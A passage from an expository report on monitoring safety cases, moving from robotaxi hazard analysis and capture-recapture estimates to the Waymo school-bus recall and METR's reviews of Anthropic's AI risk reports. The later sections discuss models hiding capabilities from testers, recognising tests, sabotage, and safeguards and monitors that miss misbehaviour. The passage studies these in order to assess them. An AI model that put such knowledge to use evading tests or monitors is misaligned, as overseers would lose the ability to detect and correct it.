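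Other studies favour STPA. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. *A system safety approach* (2019), a study of a radiotherapy machine, also reports that STPA found more causal scenarios than FMEA. FMEA may still find some hazards that STPA misses, so if the company has already used STPA, the second team will probably learn more by using FMEA than by repeating STPA.

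### Estimating how many hazards both teams missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then later catching a second sample. If half of the second sample have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can estimate the total number of hazards from those that two teams have found separately.

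Suppose the company lists 60 hazards and the second team lists 40, with 30 in common.

| | Second team found | Second team missed |
|---|---|---|
| Company found | 30 | 30 |
| Company missed | 10 | Unknown |

The second team found 30 of the company's 60 hazards, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its list of 40 implies a total of 80. In general,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 40 / 30 = 80

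where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of common entries. The teams have found 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 different hazards, so about ten remain.

The simple formula is unreliable when the overlap is small. Chapman's corrected formula is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. It gives 79.7 in the example, almost the same as before, but for lists of six and four with a single match, it gives 16.5 instead of 24.

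Caseley and colleagues applied the simple formula to the two defence contractors' hazard lists. Halfway through the project, the lists had 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, not counting optional features that the project later dropped. The formula gave an estimated total of about 68, of which the contractors had together found 56. At the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, giving an estimated total of 47, of which they had found 46.

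Caseley and colleagues suggest that the apparent improvement from 83% to 98% came about because the contractors' analyses had matured. But the number of different hazards found fell by ten, so the contractors must have dropped or merged some entries, or the auditors must have matched them differently. A different auditor made the final comparison without seeing the earlier results.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

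The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, some hazards are obvious and both teams find them. Here is another way to arrive at lists of 60 and 40 with 30 in common:

| | Actual number | Company finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| Hard hazards | 50 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
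| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

The teams work independently within each row, but there are 100 hazards instead of the estimated 80. The teams have missed 30 hazards, three times the estimated 10, and 27 of those are hard ones.

Shared training and documents have a similar effect because they lead both teams to the same hazards. They can also cause both teams to miss the same ones. If the design documents never mention that the car's sensors need cleaning, both teams may overlook dirt. Hazards that neither team could have found don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would be 80 whether there were five of them or fifty.

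The estimate would be too high if the person matching the lists failed to recognise some of the hazards that appear on both. Missing five of the 30, for example, would give 60 × 40 / 25 = 96. The estimate can also be too high if the teams deliberately look for different things, for example if one covers equipment and the other covers staff. The auditor should therefore resolve differences in wording first, then compare only the hazards in areas that both teams examined.

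### Results from software inspection

Researchers began using capture-recapture for software inspections in 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects helps to decide whether it needs another inspection. This is useful because inspections find on average only 57% of defects in code and design documents, according to a review cited by El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*.

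*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a model that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

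Researchers have also tried to correct the estimates with past data. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) reports that a correction based on experience made them more accurate. Briand and colleagues later tried adjusting for the errors in other inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed.

Two lists can still be enough to decide whether to keep looking for hazards. In simulations, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that using Chapman's formula to decide whether to reinspect led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. An estimate of ten missing hazards is a good reason for the robotaxi company to keep looking, though the company would have little reason to stop if the estimate were zero.

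### How much independence is practical

The Ministry of Defence obtained two analyses because it was already paying two competitors. Each competitor spent about 350 hours on its initial hazard list, safety criteria and first safety case. Most companies would struggle to pay for that much duplicate work, but two to four analysts from another department or a consultancy could examine the most severe losses in a few weeks.

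Each analyst should write a list alone before the team meets. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with another hazard analysis method but that their pooled results were much better. Separate lists also let the team use the capture-recapture versions for four or more inspectors, although colleagues with the same training will still tend to miss the same hazards. When an expert reviewed the study participants' apparent false alarms, some looked like credible risks. An auditor should therefore hesitate to treat an unexpected entry as an error in the hazard analysis.

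The second team cannot be completely independent, because it has to learn from the company how the car works. It can reduce this dependence by watching the cars on the road, talking to depot operators and reading accident reports from other companies. It should question the company in writing, so that an auditor can later check whether an answer revealed what the company monitors.

### Hazard analysis drafted by AI

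A language model can draft a hazard list quickly, so a company may want to use one instead of a second team. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models on hazard assessments from real car projects, all involving cars that accelerate or apply torque when they should not. Given three worked examples, every model scored at least 0.956 out of 1 on identifying who was at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 on whether its chain of events fitted the situation, often because it left out important context.

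The models were also poor at rating risk. The best scored 0.261 on a measure that gives each risk class equal weight, where 1 is perfect. When asked to write out their reasoning, they wrongly put 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures in the lowest risk class, up from 14.9% without it. Stronger models are now available and may do better. The benchmark also treats the engineers' answers as correct, so a model would lose marks for a valid point the engineers had missed, even though a cross-check is meant to find such points.

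The amount of detail varies too. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models carry out STPA on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Their software makes the model check every command for all four types of unsafe control action, but the model also proposes the commands, so it can leave one out.

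Comparing such lists automatically risks missing matches. When the software matched entries by identifier, it reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words worked better, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning, which Tetteh and colleagues regard as an upper limit. Each missed match would inflate a capture-recapture estimate of the total.

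As with AI judges, choosing models from several companies does not make their lists independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different developers answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between the errors of 15 models on estimation questions, after limiting the effect of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Kim and colleagues found two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

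None of these three studies tested hazard analysis, but they give an auditor good reason not to treat two AI drafts as independent samples. Suppose two models each list 60 hazards, with 54 in common. The formula estimates 67 hazards in total, and the two lists together contain 66, so the search looks almost complete. But two similar models could overlap this much even if both had missed many hazards.

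An AI draft is more useful alongside a list that people have written without AI. It is still uncertain how much the two would overlap, since these studies do not measure whether models and engineers miss the same hazards. The auditor should ask both teams which models they used and what documents they gave those models, because a model given the safety argument is likely to repeat its omissions. The auditor should count all the AI drafts together as one list in the estimate.

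## Using incidents and surprises to test the indicator set

Two hazard teams may overlook the same danger, and then no one discovers it until a car encounters it on the road. Every collision, near miss or odd manoeuvre gives the auditor a case in which part of the safety argument may have been false, along with a record of the indicator values at the time.

### Losses without a warning

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-indicators, which measure how well a company's indicators work. Two of them concern coverage. The first is triggered when a loss occurs at system level but no indicator lower in the safety case had crossed its threshold. A robotaxi hitting a pedestrian while all four of the company's metrics were normal would trigger it. The second is triggered when an indicator on a high-level claim crosses its threshold but none of the indicators on the claims beneath it had done so.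 The second is more useful because a run of near misses could trigger it before anyone is hurt.

The other six detect a backlog of unanalysed violations, violations with no identifiable cause, recurring violations from which engineers learn nothing, and repairs, revised indicators or revised operating limits that do not prevent further violations.

A company would have to decide which earlier violations count as a warning. Suppose it has 20 lower-level indicators, and each is crossed in one month out of 20 for unrelated reasons. In the month before a collision, there is a 64% chance that at least one is crossed by coincidence, which would cause the first meta-indicator to miss the gap. Counting only the three indicators on the branch of the argument that failed would reduce that chance to 14%.

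When the second meta-indicator reveals a gap, Ratiu and colleagues call for more lower-level indicators. A stricter threshold on an existing indicator may be enough, as with the traffic cone detector that could miss 40% of the cones without violating its threshold. Neither meta-indicator can help with an event that nobody records.

The meta-indicators are still proposals and seem not to have been tried. Herd and Heinemann also work with indicator violations, but they study how a violation should change confidence in a claim. A company could run a modest trial on its own records by counting how many of its last 50 near misses had a relevant warning in the month before.

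### Koopman's surprise arrival rate

Koopman's indicators of surprise, such as flickering classifications, are signs that a car is having trouble with something new. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), he proposes counting the surprises themselves and tracking how often they occur. If they are rare now, they will probably stay rare in the near future, provided that somebody is actively looking for them.

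The idea comes from software reliability growth models, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to judge when software is ready to ship. Testers find a fault, programmers fix it, and testing resumes until the next failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the models use the times between failures to predict, for example, the median time to the next one. The paper applies them to disengagements, in which a self-driving car under test leaves autonomous mode. It warns that outsiders can't choose the right model in advance because they know too little about how these cars learn, so they have to check each model's past predictions.

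*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) made forecasts from 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and improved them by correcting for earlier errors. It also states that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an analysis of California's records that found improvement in disengagements, not crashes, at some manufacturers.

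Koopman's metric differs because someone must first investigate each event. If the designers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly, the event is an ordinary defect. It is a surprise if the requirements left something out, or if the world contained something the designers did not know about. Suppose test drivers record 400 disengagements in one quarter and 200 over the same distance in the next. Surprises caused 30 of them in the first quarter and 40 in the second. The disengagement rate has halved, but the surprise rate has risen by a third. Either the cars have become worse at handling novelty or their surroundings have changed, so the assumption that driving conditions stay within the tested range (A2) needs re-examining.

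Classifying these events takes judgement, and a company has a motive to classify an embarrassing surprise as a defect it has already fixed. A second person should therefore classify a sample of the events without seeing the first person's answers.

### What a run without surprises proves

Suppose the robotaxis complete *n* comparable trips without a surprise. If the chance of a surprise on each trip is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so

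95% upper bound on the surprise rate ≈ 3/*n*

After 30,000 trips without a surprise, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of surprises was below 1 in 10,000. But a fleet making 5,000 trips a day could still have a surprise about every two days. A single surprise in the 30,000 trips would raise the bound to about 4.7/30,000, or 1 in 6,300.

The bound fails if future trips are unlike past ones, which can happen when the weather or the software changes. If the company drove all 30,000 trips in summer, and 10% of its winter trips are in snow with a 1 in 100 chance of a surprise on each snow trip, snow alone produces a rate of 1 surprise in 1,000 winter trips, ten times the bound.

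The bound also fails if people miss surprises or don't report them. If staff notice only one surprise in five, it becomes 15/*n*, or 1 in 2,000 trips. The company can estimate the share it misses by having reviewers watch complete recordings of randomly chosen trips. The reviewers will still miss anything the cameras did not capture.

### How often the next incident will be of a new kind

Once incidents have occurred, the company can sort them into kinds and count the kinds that have appeared only once. Good-Turing estimation, which *Blind-Spot Mass* and other work trace to a 1953 paper by Good, uses this count to estimate the probability of something not yet seen:

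chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*N*

Here *N* is the number of incidents and *N*₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind. If 12 of 200 incidents are one-offs, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. If one of the 200 were removed at random, its kind would be absent from the other 199 only if it was one of the 12.

The estimate is rough. If another ten kinds had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the 95% range at about 1% to 11%. A kind that has occurred only twice is also not well understood. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations that a machine-learned system has never encountered to those it has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times.

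The estimate depends heavily on how incidents are sorted into kinds. If the categories are so fine that every incident is unique, the estimate is 100%. If the reporting form has a box for "other" and staff tick it for all 12 one-offs, they look like one kind that has occurred 12 times, and the estimate is zero. A workable rule is to count two incidents as the same kind if the same element of the argument was false and the same repair would have prevented both.

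Changing conditions and incomplete reporting can make the estimate wrong, as they can with the bound on surprises. A new city brings new kinds of incident, and a kind that staff never report cannot appear among the one-offs. Repairs also distort the estimate. Suppose 150 of the 200 incidents were of kinds that engineers have since fixed. Over the same distance, the fleet should now have about 50 incidents, of which about 12 will be new kinds. The share of new kinds therefore rises to 24%, even though they are no more frequent than before. For this reason, the company should also report new kinds per 100,000 trips.

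Neither estimate shows how much more searching it would take to make surprises acceptably rare. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that self-driving cars face a huge number of situations that are each improbable but together too frequent to ignore. If there were 10,000 such situations, each arising once in 10 million trips, the fleet would meet one of them about every 1,000 trips, and preparing the cars for 100 of them would reduce the rate of surprises by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much to be feasible.

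### A coverage review after an incident

A coverage review adds four questions about the monitoring to the usual investigation of an incident's cause. The auditor answers them from the matrix as it stood before the incident, so that a row added afterwards can't hide a gap.

1. Which element of the argument was false?
2. Was it in the matrix?
3. Did it have a metric?
4. Did the metric move, and early enough to act on?

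| Result | Kind of gap | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The element was not in the matrix | Incomplete list | Add the row, then look for similar omissions |
| It was in the matrix but had no metric | Known gap | Check whether its weight was too low |
| It had a metric that did not move, like the leak indicator at Davis-Besse | Blind or insensitive metric | Test the metric, then change or replace it |
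| The metric moved, but too late | Too little warning | Look for a leading indicator lower in the argument |
| The metric moved in time and nobody acted | Failure of response | Leave the metric alone and correct the procedure |

An incident can involve several false elements of the safety argument, and the review should cover each one separately. The company should review near misses the same way, since there are more of them. If 15 of the first 30 reviews involved elements missing from the matrix, that would be a strong reason to repeat the hazard analysis before building more metrics.

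### Waymo and the school buses

US law requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes the software fault behind the company's December 2025 recall. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

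The false element was that a car that stops for a school bus stays stopped until the signals end. The public documents do not show whether Waymo's safety case had a separate claim for this. Waymo was measuring the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in that rate. The public documents also do not show whether the rate had a threshold, which would make it an indicator.

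The measurement changed only after cars had started passing school buses. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, although Waymo recognised it as part of this problem only later. The company decided on a repair 38 days after that case and finished installing it on 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November. A leading indicator could have counted how often a car waiting at a school bus judged that it was in the way. Engineers could have calculated this before deploying the August release by replaying recorded encounters through it.

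People outside Waymo were also counting incidents. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report and judged that earlier cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's 5 November assurance that it had updated the software, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. Other places may have no such count. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman expects that many more cases occurred where school buses have no enforcement cameras.

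A second element turned out to be false in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the repair. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

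A count of illegal passings includes both problems, so a high count after November 2025 does not by itself show that the software repair failed. Separate counts for each cause would show whether it did. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's recall query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That covers roughly 20 weeks of school, so the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 citations a week. Austin alone had counted 1.5 passings a week in autumn 2025. The difference suggests a real improvement, but a passing does not always lead to a citation, and the first known case did not. It would be better to calculate the rate per stopped bus the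 cars met than per week. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of those buses in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with how Waymo first learned of each incident and how it monitors whether its cars obey bus signals.

Other companies can ask the same four questions about their own matrices without waiting for an incident. The fictitious robotaxi company would find that A9 covers only how quickly remote staff answer, so a wrong answer given in five seconds would count as a success. Its matrix needs another row for whether the answers are right. A second person could check a random sample of answers against the recordings. If 1 answer in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

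## How independent assessors judge the monitoring

The robotaxi company's own staff could do every check described so far, but they have reasons to be lenient. They built the metrics, they want the cars on the road, and they already believe the cars are safe. An independent assessor, who is from outside the team that built the system and its safety case, judges whether the case is adequate. For the monitoring, the assessor judges whether the indicators would reveal a false claim in time and whether the company would then act.

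### Who assesses

Under British guidance on independent safety assessment, the assessor works separately from the people who design, build or operate the system. The assessor judges whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. This goes further than checking procedures, which might confirm that an engineer reviews the rate of sensor disagreements (M1) every Monday. The assessor also has to ask whether that rate would rise if camera and lidar began missing the same pedestrians, and would find that it falls.

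UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can work for the developer if sufficiently independent of the people whose work they judge. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires more independence as the danger grows. Someone who did not work on the system can assess the least critical functions, but a separate organisation must assess the most critical ones.

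A separate team inside the company knows the system and can get data quickly, but it has the same employer as the people it assesses. Consultants have other clients but may want another contract from the company. Regulators can compel a company to act, though they often know less about each system than its developers do.

A company can use both internal and external assessors. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the AI developer's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Two Anthropic employees who had not written the report reviewed it, and so did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare the public version with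 the full one.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude may catch errors in the reasoning, but its opinion on whether Claude models are safe should not count as independent.

### An assessment of the robotaxi company

Suppose an assessor visits the robotaxi company in February 2027. The assessor and the company first agree in writing which software, cities and version of the argument the assessment covers. The assessor asks for the raw logs as well as the dashboard, and for permission to interview depot staff without their managers present. The agreement should also let the assessor tell readers if the company has withheld anything that affected the findings.

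The company then freezes its matrix, and the assessor chooses which rows to examine. If there are only a dozen rows, the assessor can examine them all. In the larger example, where 240 elements could plausibly become false, the assessor could examine all 25 that have no other safeguard and a random sample of 25 from the remaining 215. If 20 of those 215 had an unsuitable metric, the random sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The company should not choose the sample, because it would probably offer the rows it had prepared best.

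For each chosen row, the assessor traces the metric to something they can observe directly. Suppose the company now measures how quickly remote staff answer (A9) and reports that 99% of calls meet the 20-second limit. The assessor sits in a parked car with a stopwatch and presses the help button. The wait is 26 seconds, but the log records 14, because the call software starts timing after a 12-second recorded greeting. Every call logged at more than 8 seconds therefore broke the limit.

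The assessor also checks which claim, if any, each of the last 50 alarms counts against. Some may come from metrics that belong to no claim, such as smooth cornering, and staff who receive many of these may start to ignore alarms in general. Others may use an outdated threshold. If a better detector missed 7 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in its tests, a 10% margin would put the threshold at 7.7. An alarm still set at 11 would not go off even if the new detector performed much worse than in its tests.

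Accepted gaps need the same scrutiny as metrics. Under the record for pedestrian behaviour (A8), cars may not exceed 30 km/h on listed streets until a metric is ready, and an estimate of the remaining risk is due by 15 January 2027. The assessor asks to see the estimate, checks recorded speeds and looks for streets missing from the list. They also ask how often the company has extended the review date, because a gap renewed three times is not really temporary.

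The assessor recalculates threshold crossings from the raw data, instead of relying on the company's list, to find out whether they led to action. If the data show 14 weeks above the limit for missed pedestrians but the list has 11, the assessor looks for the three missing weeks, then traces all 14 from the alarm to a decision, a change and a later reading. The assessor also checks the threshold's history, because the company can end a violation by raising the limit.

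Finally, the assessor grades the findings by how much they affect risk:

| Grade | Robotaxi example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cars often exceed 30 km/h on the listed streets, and A8 still has no metric | Stop serving those streets until the limit works |
| Major | The call log leaves out the first 12 seconds | Correct the metric and recalculate past results |
| Minor | Two workshop notices carry the wrong date | Correct the records |
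| Open | The company has not supplied its braking logs | Set a deadline and make no judgement until then |

The last grade prevents an unanswered question from being counted as agreement. The assessor should also not add up the findings, because one ineffective speed limit matters more than twenty wrong dates.

### The assessor's own argument

An assessor who only follows the company's argument is likely to repeat its omissions. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, show how an assessor can build a separate argument to test the company's. Their case study covers the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. An expert familiar with US nuclear regulations helped confirm that the case study reflected what assessors want to check.

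The assessor chooses a worrying topic instead of trying to cover everything. Gao and colleagues chose the claim that no credible failure in the systems supplying signals to the protection system will cause it to miss a shutdown because of its design. A company's own argument might not include this claim, because the supporting material is spread across several branches. By putting that material together, the assessor can check whether the branches connect properly.

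The same structure works for monitoring if a missed alarm takes the place of a missed shutdown:

| Part of the argument | Reactor | Robotaxi's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Faulty input systems will not cause a missed shutdown | Faulty data sources will not cause a missed alarm |
| Design | The protection system tolerates the faults | The software detects missing or impossible data |
| Operation | Staff maintain and test the equipment | Staff test each alarm every month |
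| Single random failures | One valve breaks | One car's mobile link breaks |
| Systematic failures | One technician miscalibrates all the sensors | An update shifts every car's time stamps |
| Other failures | Conservative design and diverse equipment limit the harm | Spot checks with an independent source limit the delay |

The assessor checks whether engineers have identified the failures they can foresee and describe, worked out how bad each could be, and dealt with them. All three steps are necessary. The designers of the Fukushima plant in Japan knew about tsunamis and built a seawall, but they underestimated how high the water could rise. Likewise, the robotaxi company might foresee network outages but expect them to be short, and so store only two hours of data in each car. A car that was out of contact all night would then lose most of the record.

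At the lowest level, Gao and colleagues ask for evidence that the chosen method suits the task and that people applied it properly. To support a claim that a hazard analysis found every hazard, they suggest showing that the method was likely to find them all, that the team was qualified, and that a further search found nothing new. An assessor can check the list of elements in a traceability matrix in the same way.

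Gao and colleagues also explain how the usual way of writing safety cases encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Writers start with the conclusion and split it into smaller claims, although the logic runs upwards from the evidence. When they reach the lowest claims, they are inclined to accept whatever evidence is available. Assessors who read from the top can make the same mistake.

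As a precaution, assessors can write down which results would lead to rejection before they open the data. For A7, an assessor might decide that more than 5 pedestrians in 10,000 missed by both sensors would count against the claim that the sensors fail independently. An assessor who has already seen a result of 8 may be tempted to accept it as close enough to the expected 1. Two assessors can also grade the same rows separately and compare their reasons.

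An assessor's own argument takes time to write and can have omissions too. Gao and colleagues present simplified extracts at the conceptual design stage, and they do not compare assessors who use the method with assessors who don't. They suggest that several small arguments about particular concerns may work as well as one large one, which would make the method practical for a short assessment.

### What vehicle regulators ask for

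UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's control. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the system, deal with safety gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

UN guidelines on assessing automated driving describe a broader purpose for in-service monitoring. The monitoring should confirm the pre-launch safety assessment once vehicles are on the road, reveal new traffic scenarios for future tests, and produce lessons for other manufacturers. The UN's newer rules, which its working party on automated vehicles approved in draft in January 2026, cover automated driving systems in general. They combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, testing, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

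An authority that receives both a safety case and field data can compare them, but it could confirm the overall conclusion without checking each claim. If the robotaxi's camera and lidar began missing the same pedestrians, the fleet might drive for months before anyone was hurt, and until then the field data would appear to confirm the original assessment.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an outcome-based standard that requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has to monitor their general performance and publish reports. It can demand information from companies, and withholding safety-relevant information can be a crime. The government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so many of the detailed duties are still to come.

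Comparing outcomes with human drivers is essential, but it relies on lagging indicators. It could therefore take years to determine whether a small fleet meets the standard.

Neither the UN rules nor the Act requires a company to match each claim to an indicator and list the claims that have none. UL 4600 comes closer because it ties each indicator to a claim, but the assessor must still decide how many unmonitored claims are acceptable. A regulator could close much of this gap by asking for the safety case and a list of the unmonitored elements that matter most to its argument.

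### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

AI developers have begun to invite outside assessors as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers several ways the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument that this risk is low has eight main claims. The right-hand column of the table lists possible ways each claim could turn out to be false while the models are in use.

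| Claim in the report, shortened | Possible observation against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model does something that testers thought it could not do unnoticed |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known kinds of misbehaviour become more frequent or more serious |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely | Reviewers discover the same serious misbehaviour in many kinds of work |
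| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | A model causes serious harm in one unusual setting |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors miss planted examples of such behaviour |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown misalignment across all contexts | A model evades several safeguards in a realistic test |
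| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | An incident happens in a way the report did not consider |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Investigators find that somebody tampered with training |

Tracing matters for the first claim because a model that could hide an ability from its testers could score low whether the claim was true or false. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

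In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could therefore check Anthropic's written reasoning and evidence, but they couldn't trace each claim to live data the way the robotaxi's assessor did.

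The assessors' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

METR can consistently agree with the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. A person can believe that a bridge will hold because only bicycles cross it, even if the engineer's calculations are poor, but the bridge would need a new assessment before lorries used it. METR's agreement depends heavily on what the models cannot do, so readers should not extend it to much more capable models.

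METR's verdict also drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. When assessors can't publish such evidence, they should at least state whether it makes the case stronger or weaker.

Anthropic could have redacted METR's review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all their conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, but the reviewers had started under the earlier terms and did not have that access.

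### Checking the evidence behind a correct conclusion

In an earlier review, METR had also assessed the conclusion separately from its support. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic cited as evidence, because the sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

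A sample can be too small even when every answer is favourable. If 20 randomly sampled employees all answered no to a question, up to 14% of all employees could still answer yes, at 95% confidence. Even a survey of every employee might not help if the question was poorly worded.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It recommended better surveys and more leading indicators of AI progress. METR published its original review beside the updated one, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic revised its report.

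In its November review of the corresponding section in the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| Review | Access | Conclusion on risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
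| May 2026, automated research | Report and other non-public material | Very low | The report's evidence does not establish this |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Low, as a best guess | The report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive non-public data | Low | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

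The early warning threshold is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low, so METR's two November findings do not conflict. But a threshold works poorly if a well-informed assessor can't tell whether it has been crossed. The company and the assessor should agree beforehand on the measurement, the period and what happens if the result is unclear. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous risk report. When a threshold changes, an assessor can apply both versions to the same data and report whether the change affects the answer.

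### Access and confidentiality

Companies can show assessors much more than they publish. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials about its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places. It also summarised the redactions for readers of the public version.

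Giving assessors more access can leave readers with less evidence to examine. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much deeper access than the misalignment review. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors advance faster.

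Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Readers therefore could not apply their own judgement where it would have been most useful. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An assessor of the robotaxi company could similarly list a confidential braking test and state how it affected the grade for braking delay.

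A second assessor could also examine the confidential evidence separately. If both reach the same judgement, outsiders have some reassurance without seeing the data. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had trained together, used the same AI model or discussed the case beforehand.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for deep access. Outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although serious risks can arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally. They also could not tell whether the company's monitors covered every deployment or how staff responded to worrying behaviour, and a coverage assessment needs both facts. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit if companies accept its argument.

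### Who pays and who can stop the system

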